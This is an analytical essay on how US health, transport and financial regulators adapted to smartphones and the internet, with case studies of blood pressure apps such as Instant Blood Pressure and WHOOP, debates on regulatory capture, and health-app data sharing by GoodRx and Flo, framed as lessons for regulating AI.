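# How health, transport and financial regulators absorbed the internet and smartphones, and what follows for AI

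## What sectoral regulators do, and how to judge whether they absorbed a technology

Most countries have separate sectoral regulators for medicine, transport and finance. These are public bodies, each with legal powers over one industry or activity. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards for cars, and several federal and state agencies supervise banks. Legislatures set up most of these bodies long before the public had web browsers. From the mid-1990s the internet, and after 2007 the smartphone, moved much of the activity they regulate, from prescriptions and taxi rides to share trades and payments, onto networks and devices that the drafters of the statutes had not anticipated.

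How the regulators coped matters now because governments have to decide whether the same bodies can handle artificial intelligence (AI). Like the internet, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that many industries use it for many purposes. Governments could instead, or in addition, rely on horizontal laws, such as data protection law and the European Union's AI Act, which apply across industries.

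### Triggers and instruments

A sectoral regulator has power over a product only if a legal fact, the jurisdictional trigger, brings the product under the regulator's statute. In the United States, an instrument is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a wristband sold for counting steps and one sold for detecting an irregular heartbeat can contain the same sensor but have a different legal status. For vehicles the trigger is the intended place of use, so federal safety standards cover machines built primarily for public roads but not farm tractors. In banking the trigger is the type of transaction, so a company that takes deposits from the public generally needs a bank charter, while one that lends its shareholders' money generally does not.

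Each of these triggers depends on assumptions about how the industry works, and a new product can make those assumptions wrong without breaking any rule. The OECD's *The impact of emerging technologies on economic regulators*, which draws on 14 case studies from nine countries, gives ride-hailing as an example. The driver is both a customer of the app and the supplier of the ride, and the business involves transport, financial, and health and safety regulators at once. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) traces this kind of mismatch back to the Model T.

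Regulators also differ in when they can act. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, distinguish technologies that need approval before sale from those that regulators control only after people have adopted them. A century ago, the distinction depended on scarcity. Radio stations compete for limited spectrum, and within ten years of Marconi's 1896 demonstration, governments were meeting in Berlin to regulate radio. Telephone companies could always add more wire, and Congress did not regulate them until 1910, 34 years after Bell's patent. Today regulators usually require prior approval on safety grounds, as they do for drugs and medical devices but never did for the internet.

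Once a product falls under a regulator's statute, the regulator has a choice of instruments. A binding rule is a requirement that a legislature, or a regulator with delegated power, can enforce by penalty. American agencies make most of theirs under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946: the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone who cares to send them, and issues a final text, which the losers may challenge in court. This can take years. Guidance is quicker. It is a regulator's published statement of how it reads the law, and it binds nobody, although, as DeMuth (2019), in *Can the Administrative State Be Tamed?*, observes, it still affects what firms do. (A company that needs the agency's approval for its next product will think hard before ignoring the agency's views.)

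Enforcement discretion is a separate case, in which the regulator holds that a product falls under the law but decides not to apply the requirements, as the FDA has done with many health apps. To customers, this can look the same as having no regulator. The legal difference is large, because the agency can start enforcing the requirements itself, whereas if the law has no trigger that covers the product, only a legislature can add one.

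### Whether the internet needed law of its own

Lawyers argued over the general problem early. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, told a conference at the University of Chicago that "cyberspace" was no more a legal subject than horses were. He argued that courts decide many cases about selling horses, licensing them and being kicked by them, but anyone who wants to understand those cases should study contract, property and tort. He also argued that lawyers' predictions about technology are usually false, and that because the law had not yet worked out what to do about photocopiers, there was little reason to expect it to do better with a technology that was changing much faster. He mostly advised leaving things alone, and otherwise clarifying property rights and making bargaining easier so that people could make their own arrangements.

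Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, answered that general rules depend on features of the physical world that the internet removes. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children more or less works in a shop. A website in the 1990s received only a request for a page, which did not show the visitor's age. Similarly, a shopper would notice an employee following her with a notebook and could walk out, but online tracking is invisible, so she has no chance to refuse it. Lessig argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", which online means the software and hardware, or "code". When the code changes, an unchanged law can stop having its old effect.

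Lessig also concluded, against the libertarian mood of the time, that governments can press the people who write code to change it, so how far the internet can be regulated depends on its design. He did not trust the market to produce the right design unaided, because he thought businesses gained too much from collecting personal data for voluntary privacy schemes to succeed. He also warned that a government acting through code might conceal its role, since users tend to assume that software limits are unavoidable.

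Easterbrook has the stronger argument about the unreliability of forecasts, but he was writing about property, and his argument applies poorly to regulated industries. Contract and tort law apply to a new product automatically, whereas a sectoral statute applies only if the product meets the statute's trigger. When it does not, his advice to "keep doing what you have been doing" can leave a patient or depositor without protections she had the year before. Following Lessig's point, it is more useful to ask each regulator which physical fact the old rule depended on and whether that fact still held when the service moved to a phone.

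AI has revived the dispute. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues, much as Easterbrook did, that general tort, contract and criminal law can govern new technology as court decisions slowly accumulate, while statutes written in alarm entrench the largest firms and soon become outdated. This argument fits sectoral regulators poorly, since they exist partly because lawmakers thought that a lawsuit after the injury was too late.

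### Threats, rules and timing

Suppose the trigger applies and the product is changing every few months. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argued that a regulator in this position will often do better to warn firms than to write rules for them. He had in mind warning letters, official speeches, interpretations and private meetings that tell firms what conduct will lead the agency to act against them. As Brito (2014) points out in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, this excludes guidelines and studies that carry no warning, so the proposal is narrower than a defence of guidance in general. Wu reasoned that a rule based on poor facts is likely to be bad and to last a long time, with litigation prolonging the uncertainty, while doing nothing gives the public no say as an industry takes shape. He thought threats were much harder to justify in settled industries.

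Brito's leading example comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. In 2004 its chairman, Michael Powell, told internet providers in a speech to let customers reach the applications of their choice. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting anything. Brito considers this a scandal because the commission had enforced a speech. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the commission had no jurisdiction over another provider's internet service. Brito also argues that agencies don't have to choose between a premature rule and no action, because an agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it.

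*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) makes the opposite criticism, that threats are too weak to be left standing. Cortez argues that a flexible first response hardens into a feeble default, which the agency leaves in place until a disaster revives interest. He therefore thinks threats should be a short prelude to law. He criticizes the FDA's early treatment of medical software and praises the FCC's internet policy, because the FCC followed its threats with binding rules. The FCC example now looks weaker, since moving quickly from threats to rules does little good if the agency lacks the authority to make them, and in January 2014 a court struck down the core of the FCC's rules, again for lack of authority.

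There is a political reason to expect the hardening that Cortez describes. Agencies must show a good deal of evidence before they can regulate, so they wait. According to Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risk*, the new industry uses that time to consolidate and gain political allies, and by the time the evidence is in, the industry can block the rule. He proposes a drastic remedy, a moratorium on the risky product while the agency runs experiments. Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, are more hopeful about informal methods and see guidance as a provisional rule that invites revision. The dates on the documents show whether agencies do revise it.

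### Capture

Regulators may also be slow, or quick, because an industry wants them to be. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971), the standard source for this suspicion, argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. It argues that firms seek subsidies, price-fixing and measures against substitute products, but most of all want control over the entry of rivals, since a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who will share it. For example, when trucks began to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

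Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of a regulated industry and away from the public purpose it was meant to serve. Stigler's article described the idea but never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. When an industry gained from a regulation, Stigler's followers inferred that the industry had arranged it. But every regulation benefits somebody, so the fact that an industry gained does not by itself show capture.

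Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest was, in terms that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Very little of the famous evidence passes. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come round to the railways' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter made a prediction. Carpenter and Moss have doubts about the proof of industry intent even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had let in no new trunk airline between 1938 and the time Stigler was writing.

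Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry has bent the rules but the public is still better off than with no rules; under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rules or a wholly new agency. They concede that their test may miss real cases, since intent is hard to document. Engstrom (2013) stresses that any claim about capture also requires an account of what an uncaptured agency would have done, which is difficult to establish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest. That works less well for new technology, because a statute from 1938 or 1976 doesn't mention smartphones and one has to argue by analogy from its purpose. Still, a strict test is better than relying on accusations. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of FDA rulemaking,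 found that interest groups tend to call a rulemaking captured when they have failed to get their way.

Both incumbents and entrants can capture the regulator of a new technology, but they tend to want different things. Incumbents usually want rules that keep newcomers out, as the railways did. Entrants more often want an exemption, a lighter category of their own or simply delay, and Wansley describes how they entrench themselves while regulators wait. An entrant can become an incumbent within ten years. Lemley and Wansley (2024) argue in *Coopting Disruption* that the American technology giants, all of them once entrants, now seek regulation that makes it harder for startups to compete. A regulator may therefore have been captured whether it left a long gap in the rules or wrote new ones.

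### Four measures and seven cases

Four measures allow comparison between industries as different as medicine and share trading. The first and simplest is the number of years from mass use of the product to the first binding rule for it. This figure is sometimes a range because mass use has no official date, and guidance does not count as a rule, however closely firms follow it. The second is the share of the activity that the rule covered, after subtracting exemptions, products that did not trigger the rule, and products against which the regulator chose not to enforce it. The third is whether the regulator collected data on how its rules were working and changed them for that reason, rather than because of a lost lawsuit or a lobbying campaign. The fourth is measured outcomes for the people affected, such as injuries, financial losses, prices and access to a service, preferably compared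 with places or periods without the rule.

The first measure is not enough on its own, as the telephone shows. Black and Murray report that Americans made 37 calls a day per 1,000 people in 1895 and 391 in 1910, the year Congress first regulated the business. The wait was therefore about 15 years, but Black and Murray call the resulting rule discredited and blame it directly for the AT&T monopoly.

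The seven cases are blood pressure apps, health data outside medical privacy law, online prescribing, ride-hailing, phone use by drivers, share trading, and payment apps. In each, a regulator already had power over the older activity, the new product reached a mass public, and enough time has passed for someone to have measured the results. The cases cover all three sectors and include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of product for the regulator.

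Seven cases are enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as that regulators are always too slow, and to show how a delay came about, but not to estimate how often regulators fail. Failures are better documented than quiet successes, so any selection from the written record probably leans towards failure. Carpenter and Moss criticise scholars for claiming success for capture theory on the basis of selected cases. The seven cases are also not independent, since several involve the same phones, the same investors and often the same Congress. Most are American, because the record there is fullest, and American regulators share power with fifty states in a way that few others do. British, European, Australian and Kenyan experience provides a partial check on that American bias.

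## Blood pressure apps and the US medical device regulator

The FDA regulated blood pressure monitors long before smartphones existed. An automatic arm cuff is a class II device, the middle of the agency's three risk classes, and its manufacturer must normally obtain clearance before selling it by showing that it is as safe and effective as a monitor already on the market. Accuracy matters because high blood pressure (hypertension) often has no symptoms, so a person with a faulty monitor is unlikely to notice the fault. When phones and wristbands began to offer the same measurement, the FDA had to decide whether their makers needed clearance too.

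### A draft policy that lasted eighteen years

The FDA already had a poor record with software. In 1987, partly because software-controlled radiation machines had killed several patients, it published a draft policy on which computer products it would regulate. An important test was whether a competent person could step in before the software's output affected a patient. *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) reports that the agency relied on this draft for 18 years without finalising it or writing comprehensive software regulations, then withdrew it in 2005 and put nothing in its place.

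The first iPhone went on sale two years later. In 2009 an Apple executive connected one to a blood pressure monitor in front of an audience of thousands. The FDA issued draft guidance on mobile medical apps in July 2011 and finalized it in September 2013, by which time Apple was offering consumers roughly 13,000 health apps. Cortez thought the agency was repeating its old mistake of relying on non-binding documents. He had a point, although the FDA did finish this guidance, in 26 months. The guidance also rested on binding law, since an app that measured blood pressure as a cuff does was subject to the existing rules for cuffs whatever the guidance said.

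The final guidance sorted apps into three tiers. The lowest tier held apps that are not medical devices, such as an electronic textbook. The middle tier held apps that might meet the definition of a device but posed little risk, such as a diary in which a patient types the readings from her own cuff. The FDA exercised enforcement discretion over these apps and kept active oversight for the top tier, which it called mobile medical apps. Mobile medical apps either extend a regulated device, as when a phone controls the inflation of a cuff, or use the phone's sensors or an attachment to perform the function of a regulated device.

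Under the FDA's guidance, selling a general-use phone that runs somebody else's medical app does not make a company a device manufacturer, and neither does distributing the app through a store. This follows from the intended-use trigger, and it spared the stores from judging clinical evidence for thousands of products. But Apple and Google could take a bad app off sale much faster than the FDA could, and the guidance did not require them to look for bad apps. In Lessig's terms, the FDA chose not to put pressure on the two companies with the most control over the code.

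By March 2013, when a House committee held hearings on health software, the agency had reviewed about 100 apps, taking roughly 110 days for each. That is a long time for a developer who issues a new version every few weeks. There were 13,000 apps on sale, but many of them, such as exercise logs, needed no review. The number of unreviewed apps mattered less than what would happen when a developer put a top-tier app on sale without asking the agency.

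### Instant Blood Pressure

A Californian startup, Aura Labs, released an app called Instant Blood Pressure on June 4, 2014. Users entered their age, sex, height and weight, put a finger over the phone's camera and light, and held the phone against their chest until it displayed a reading. Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) report in *User experience of instant blood pressure* that people downloaded the app more than 148,000 times, at up to $4.99 a copy, and that it earned over $600,000. It ranked among the 50 most-downloaded iTunes apps on 156 of its 421 days on sale, and on 72 of those days it outranked the paid version of Angry Birds. It disappeared from the store on July 30, 2015, for reasons that remain unclear.

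Doctors at Johns Hopkins University tested the app in the following weeks. They analysed readings from 85 adults recruited at the university's clinics, who had an average age of 57 and about half of whom had a history of hypertension. Each participant sat quietly for five minutes and then took two readings with the app and two with a validated automatic cuff, in random order. The researchers excluded people whose cuff readings varied too much to serve as a steady reference. The app's readings differed from the cuff's by an average of 12.4 millimetres of mercury for systolic pressure (the upper number) and 10.1 for diastolic (the lower). The researchers had set 5 as the acceptable limit. The worst result, quoted in Fortune's *This Best-Selling Blood Pressure App Gave Highly Inaccurate Results* (2016), was that 77.5% of people with blood pressure in the hypertensive range would be "falsely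 reassured" that it was not.

The average participant had a systolic pressure of 126, well under the threshold of 140, so the 77.5% figure comes from a minority of a small sample and could be some way off. But a larger sample is unlikely to clear the app, because there is evidence of why it failed. Plante (2018), in *Auralife Instant Blood Pressure App in Measuring Resting Heart Rate*, reports that participants' age, sex, height and weight accounted for 66% of the variation in the app's systolic readings and 82% in its diastolic readings, compared with 12% for both types of reading from the cuff. To a large extent, then, the app was displaying a typical blood pressure for a person of that age, sex and build, which would tend to reassure people whose pressure was high.

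KQED's *Researchers Find Blood Pressure App Highly Inaccurate, CEO Cries Scientific Misconduct* reports that Aura called the study's methodology faulty on the day the study appeared. The app's developers later suggested that the test procedure had disturbed the participants' circulation. Plante replied with the app's heart rate readings from the same sessions, which differed from the cuff's by only 2.8 beats per minute on average. This is indirect evidence against the developers' suggestion, since a steady pulse does not guarantee a steady blood pressure. It is harder for Aura to explain why the app depended on what the user had typed in.

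The Johns Hopkins team also asked 81 of the participants to guess their blood pressure beforehand and to rate the app afterwards, before they saw the cuff's results. Three quarters enjoyed using it and about half thought it accurate. People whose reading was well above their guess enjoyed the app less, and were less inclined to check again, than people whose reading roughly matched. Plante and colleagues conclude that false reassurance may have improved the app's ratings and sales. The survey was small and followed a single session, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the defect partly accounted for the app's four-star average in Apple's store, and ratings would have led buyers who relied on them towards the worse product. Neither study followed buyers over time, so the number who went without treatment because of the app is unknown.

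### The case the FTC brought

In December 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers against deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with Aura and its founder. The FTC can act against false or unsupported claims, so it did not have to establish that the app was a medical device. It had studies that contradicted Aura's advertising, which promised that the app could replace a cuff and would be just as accurate. It also had a five-star review by "ARCHIE1986", whom FTC staff identified as Aura's chief executive, Ryan Archdeacon.

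The FDA could also have acted. The app used a phone's sensors to do the work of a class II device, which put it in the top tier. Aura might have pointed to its disclaimers. Its website described the app as "for recreational use only", according to HealthDay's *Smartphone Blood-Pressure App Often Wrong, Study Finds*. But the FDA judges intended use from a product's design and promotion as well as its small print, and Aura's promises that the app could replace the cuff would have made that defence difficult. Neither the FTC's announcement nor the Johns Hopkins papers mention any FDA action against Aura. The most likely explanation is that a deception case was simpler to prove, and that once the FTC had taken it up, the FDA had less reason to act. That division of labour is reasonable, but deception cases come after the sale, and Congress had required clearance for such devices so that someone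 would check them before they were sold.

The court imposed a judgment of $595,945.27, close to the app's total sales, but suspended it because the defendants could not pay. Aura therefore had to pay nothing unless it had lied about its finances. The order also barred unsupported health claims and required human clinical testing to support any future claims about blood pressure. Inside Privacy's *Blood Pressure App Settles FTC Deception Charges* adds that Aura faced ten years of reporting and compliance audits. By then the app had been off sale for 16 months, but people who had already bought it could still use it, which was the lead researcher's main worry.

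Consumerist's *Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger Will Not Measure Your Blood* found similar apps still on sale after the case, some of them labelled as pranks or entertainment. When Consumerist asked why the FTC had left them alone, an FTC attorney replied that the agency had limited resources and that Aura's app had been one of the top-grossing health and fitness apps when the investigation began. The FTC hoped the case would deter other developers.

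### What Congress removed, and what the FDA tried instead

Four days after the court signed the Aura order, President Obama signed the 21st Century Cures Act. The act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for running hospitals, keeping some patient records, storing or displaying medical data, and, in some cases, helping doctors make decisions. The important exclusion for consumer gadgets covers software that is meant to help people live healthily and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.

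This was binding law, passed nine and a half years after the first iPhone, but it removed products from the FDA's authority. The immediate change was small because the agency had already decided to leave most such apps alone, but it now needs Congress to bring lifestyle software back under its oversight. The Act lets the FDA reclaim records, data display and decision software functions that it finds reasonably likely to cause serious harm, though it has no such clause for lifestyle software. The Act would not have exempted Instant Blood Pressure, because an app that offers to replace a cuff is related to diagnosis.

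According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), low-risk software that promotes healthy living and makes no reference to disease is not a device. A low-risk physical product sold for the same purpose gets only enforcement discretion, meaning that the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements. The same applies to any low-risk product, including software, whose maker claims that healthy habits may help with a chronic condition such as type 2 diabetes. A wristband and its app can therefore escape the same requirements on different legal grounds, and enforcement discretion is much easier to withdraw than the software exclusion.

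The FDA knew that its procedures suited software badly. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert, short for precertification, which shifted attention from the product to the company. A developer that could show sound engineering and monitoring would get a shorter review for each new app, or no review for some low-risk apps, and in return would supply data on how its products performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. This was the agency's most serious attempt to learn from software already on sale, and it ended in September 2022 because the agency lacked the necessary legal authority. The law required the FDA to judge products, so it had to put its test cases through an existing review route that suited few of them. It also could not require participants to hand over data. The agency concluded that a new system would need new legislation.

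Congress has not granted that authority. The Congressional Research Service reports that in a newer pilot, TEMPO, the FDA plans to exercise enforcement discretion towards selected digital health devices and gather data on their risks and benefits. The bargain is similar to Pre-Cert's, but the FDA already has the power to exercise enforcement discretion.

### WHOOP

The next dispute over blood pressure involved WHOOP, a Boston company with far more money and better connections than Aura. WHOOP sells a screenless fitness band. In May 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's daily systolic and diastolic pressure from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after calibration against an ordinary cuff. WHOOP had not sought clearance. It told the FDA, in two meetings and a letter, that the feature was for wellness and that the Cures Act exclusion applied.

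The FDA disagreed and sent WHOOP a warning letter on July 14 (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2025). It held that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure, so a company that offers one intends a diagnostic use regardless of its disclaimers. The agency had always treated blood pressure monitors this way, and had cleared some whose labels never mentioned hypertension. It also noted that WHOOP advertised "medical-grade" insights, that a dial coloured the readings green, yellow or orange, and that some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

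The agency added that the feature would fall outside its wellness policy even if WHOOP were right about intended use, because "Providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function." It described how falsely low readings at home could harm someone with hypertension. When her doctor measures a high reading, she and the doctor may attribute it to "white coat hypertension", the rise that some people have only in a clinic. She may then get treatment late or never, which puts her at risk of stroke, heart attack or kidney failure.

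In *WHOOP, There It Is* (2026), Karow, a consultant to device companies, thought the argument from inherent association went too far. By the same logic, she wrote, a bathroom scale would be a medical device because weight is associated with obesity. Her criticism of the legal argument is fair, since that argument left little room for the exclusion Congress had written. But it doesn't address the argument about risk, because people can easily tell when a bathroom scale is badly wrong, but not when a blood pressure estimate is. Karow also criticized WHOOP for selling the feature only in its most expensive membership, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical, which she thought invited customers to see it as medical too.

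In August, WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Although the FDA had threatened seizure, an injunction and fines, WHOOP kept selling the feature and marketed it in much the same way for the rest of the year. Meanwhile, Apple obtained clearance for a feature that notifies users of possible hypertension, and a smaller company, Aktiia, obtained clearance for a blood pressure monitor.

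The agency then changed its position in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6. A product that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if its maker intends the reading solely for wellness. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington, calls this a departure from the agency's earlier view. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn band that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess "activity and recovery", which closely describes WHOOP's product. The FDA now says that such technology poses no safety risk requiring specific controls, so long as the blood pressure values are validated. It had said nearly the opposite 25 weeks earlier, and the new guidance cites no study of accuracy or harm to explain the change.

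Under the guidance, the maker may not refer to a disease, claim clinical accuracy, offer the product as a substitute for a cleared device or prompt any specific medical action. If the product displays values that look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. But the maker's own testing can serve as validation, and the guidance does not require anyone to send the results to the FDA. The agency also says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. Aura's advertising would have broken these conditions. An equally inaccurate app with more careful advertising would also break them, but the FDA would probably not find out until somebody like the Johns Hopkins team tested it.

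An exempt band may display a reading of 165 over 100 and suggest that it could help to see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal or mention hypertension. These limits have the odd effect of requiring the maker to withhold the explanation that a worried customer most needs.

The FDA closed the matter on June 17, 2026. In its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency wrote that because of changes to the feature and its labelling, and consistent with the new guidance, it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified". The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the changes included moving the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would mistake them for clinical categories. The letter does not cover other WHOOP products or later versions of this one. The FDA used its enforcement discretion and did not find that WHOOP had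 been right about the law, so a future FDA could withdraw the guidance and pursue the matter again.

### Restraint, harm and the question of capture

For most health apps, the FDA's restraint was sensible. A wrong calorie count rarely hurts anyone, and an agency that averaged 110 days per review could not have reviewed thousands of step counters without neglecting insulin pumps. The tiers were meant to free the FDA to focus on risky products. Instant Blood Pressure was one of these, yet it was on sale for almost 14 months. An average review would have taken less than four months and would very probably have kept it off the market. The law already covered the app, so the gap was in enforcement and did not result from the FDA's leniency towards calorie counters.

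Another argument for restraint is that even a rough reading is useful. Karow asks what harm there is in someone with hypertension wanting an idea of her blood pressure, when the next step after a warning sign is probably a proper test. That holds for readings that are too high, which send people to a doctor who can correct them, but not for readings that are too low, because a reassuring number gives people no reason to get tested. The Johns Hopkins study found falsely low readings of this kind. WHOOP's feature may be far more accurate than Aura's, because it is calibrated against a cuff and so starts from a real measurement. But neither of the FDA's letters gives a figure for its accuracy, even after a year of argument about whether it was safe.

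Industry lobbied for both the Cures Act and the change in the wellness policy. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, that amounts to capture only if policy moved away from the public interest and the industry intended and helped to cause the move. For the Cures Act, the evidence of intent is good. IBM and the medical records company athenahealth had publicly backed a 2014 Senate bill, the PROTECT Act, that would have removed a broader range of health software from the FDA's control. But on this evidence the Act does not meet the test, because the evidence that it moved policy away from the public interest is weak. Congress passed something narrower, and the lifestyle exclusion mostly wrote into law what the FDA was already doing by choice.

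The 2026 guidance comes closer. In July 2025 the FDA itself had defined the public interest, writing that people with hypertension should not receive false reassurance from a monitor nobody had checked. Six months later it dropped the check, and WHOOP benefited directly. The company had clearly tried to get this result by defying the warning, arguing its case on television and bypassing the agency to appeal to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Karow had expected the appeal to Kennedy to fail and admits she was wrong.

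The charge of regulatory capture is plausible but unproven, because officials might have changed the rule without any pressure from WHOOP. In late June 2025, before the warning letter, Kennedy told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) names WHOOP's among such devices. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January guidance as part of a general policy of leaving alone products that simply provide information. The industry was also divided, since Apple and Aktiia had made the effort to obtain clearance and now faced a competitor that did not need it. Messages between WHOOP, Kennedy's department and the FDA in the second half of 2025 could settle whether the company's pressure changed the rule.

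Engstrom asks what an uncaptured agency would have done, which is easier to answer here than in most cases. An agency that wanted cheap wearables but worried about false reassurance could have waived clearance on condition that makers publish their validation results, so that doctors and rival companies could check them. The FDA asked for validation but let manufacturers keep the results to themselves.

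## Health data that medical privacy law did not reach

In the United States, what a company may legally do with a person's blood pressure reading depends largely on what kind of company it is. A clinic that gave an advertiser a list of its patients with high blood pressure would break federal law. But for most of the smartphone era, an app developer that gave an advertiser the same kind of list of its users risked legal action mainly if it had promised not to share their data.

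### A law about who holds the data

Congress passed the federal medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), in 1996, mainly to help people keep their health insurance and to move insurance claims onto standard electronic forms. Because electronic records are easier to leak, the act also required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law by a set deadline. Congress missed the deadline, and HHS issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000.

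The rule's scope reflects that origin in billing. It binds health plans, the clearinghouses that convert claims from one format to another, and health care providers who send such transactions electronically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for them. All of these may share identifiable information for treatment, payment and routine operations. For most other purposes they need the patient's authorisation, with exceptions for purposes such as public health and law enforcement. When one of them lawfully passes information to an outsider, the rule does not apply to the outsider's copy.

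Whether HIPAA covers a health app depends on whom the developer works for. Under guidance from HHS (2016), a developer who offers an app, such as a symptom diary, on behalf of a hospital may be a business associate and so come under HIPAA. If a patient downloads the same app on her own initiative, HIPAA does not cover what she types into it.

This boundary made more sense in 2000, when few organisations outside medicine and insurance had a reason to keep a record of a stranger's prescriptions. The answer to Lessig's question about physical facts is that the rule depended on medical information staying with the people who provided treatment or paid for it. Smartphone users then began giving the same information to companies that did neither.

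### One prescription, from the clinic to Facebook

Suppose a doctor prescribes a patient a drug for high blood pressure. HIPAA protects the doctor's and the pharmacy's records of the prescription. To save money, the patient uses a coupon from GoodRx, a website and app for comparing drug prices that more than 55 million people have visited or used since January 2017. When she buys the drug, a pharmacy benefit manager (a company that administers drug claims) confirms the purchase to GoodRx, so GoodRx also knows which drug she bought.

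According to the FTC, GoodRx compiled lists in August 2019 of users who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook, which matched them to user profiles. According to the complaint, which MediaPost's *GoodRx Fined For Allegedly Sharing Consumer Data With Ad Platforms* quotes, GoodRx labelled these people by the medicine they had bought and then showed them health advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

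GoodRx had promised never to share health information with advertisers, and its telehealth homepage displayed a seal suggesting it complied with HIPAA. The HIPAA Journal's *Majority of Americans Mistakenly Believe Health App Data is Covered by HIPAA* reports that most Americans wrongly think HIPAA covers health apps, so many visitors probably believed the seal.

Someone at GoodRx had to compile those lists, but other apps send data automatically because their developers build in analytics companies' software that records what users do. The FTC (2021) alleged that Flo, a period and fertility tracker with more than 100 million users, used such software to send Facebook, Google and two smaller analytics firms records called "app events", some of which revealed that a user was pregnant. Flo had promised to keep health data private, and it set no limits on what the recipients could do with it.

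### What health apps sent, and to whom

Grundy, Chiu and colleagues (2019) published the best measurement of this traffic in *Data sharing practices of medicines related apps and the mobile ecosystem*. They started with 821 Android apps, mostly from the top-100 lists in four countries, and chose 24 that dealt with medicines, asked for user input and were likely to collect personal data. They then invented four users (a doctor, a pharmacist and two consumers) and used each app in depth as one of them.

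Apps often encrypt or encode the data they send, so the researchers could not simply read it. They ran each app 14 times to learn its normal traffic, then changed one fact about the user, such as location, and ran it again. If the traffic changed, the app had sent that fact to somebody. They repeated the change and the extra run for 28 types of data.

Nineteen of the 24 apps (79%) shared user data. Seventeen sent it out of the phone, and the privacy policies of two more revealed sharing. The data went to 55 organisations. About a third provided infrastructure such as cloud storage, and the other 37 collected or analysed data, often for advertising. Many analytics firms charge developers little or nothing. Flurry, which received data from Flo, gave developers free statistics on their apps' users in return for the right to use and publish aggregate information about those users.

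The 79% figure includes data that apps sent to their own developers. The items that apps shared most often were the phone's name, its operating system version, browsing behaviour and the user's email address. Only a few apps sent a list of the user's drugs. But technical details can identify a person once a company combines them, and Google received data from many sources. The recipients also advertised that they could pass data on to 216 further organisations, including a credit reporting agency. Grundy and colleagues did not observe this onward sharing, so the data may not have reached those organisations. Their sample was small, and they picked apps that were likely to share data.

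*Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* (Huckvale, Torous and Larsen, 2019) examined 36 leading apps for depression and quitting smoking. Of these, 29 sent data to services run by Facebook or Google, and only 12 accurately disclosed this in a privacy policy. A later review of 23 women's health apps, *Privacy, Data Sharing, and Data Security Policies of Women's mHealth Apps*, found that 20 shared user data with third parties and only one let users opt out of behavioural tracking.

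### A rule that waited 13 years

Congress had noticed part of the gap early. In 2009 it told the FTC to write a rule for companies that held consumers' health records outside HIPAA, and the FTC issued the Health Breach Notification Rule the same year. The rule required vendors of personal health records to notify customers, the FTC and in some cases the press if anyone acquired a customer's identifiable health information without that customer's authorisation. It came two years after the first iPhone, which on paper made it one of the fastest responses in the seven cases.

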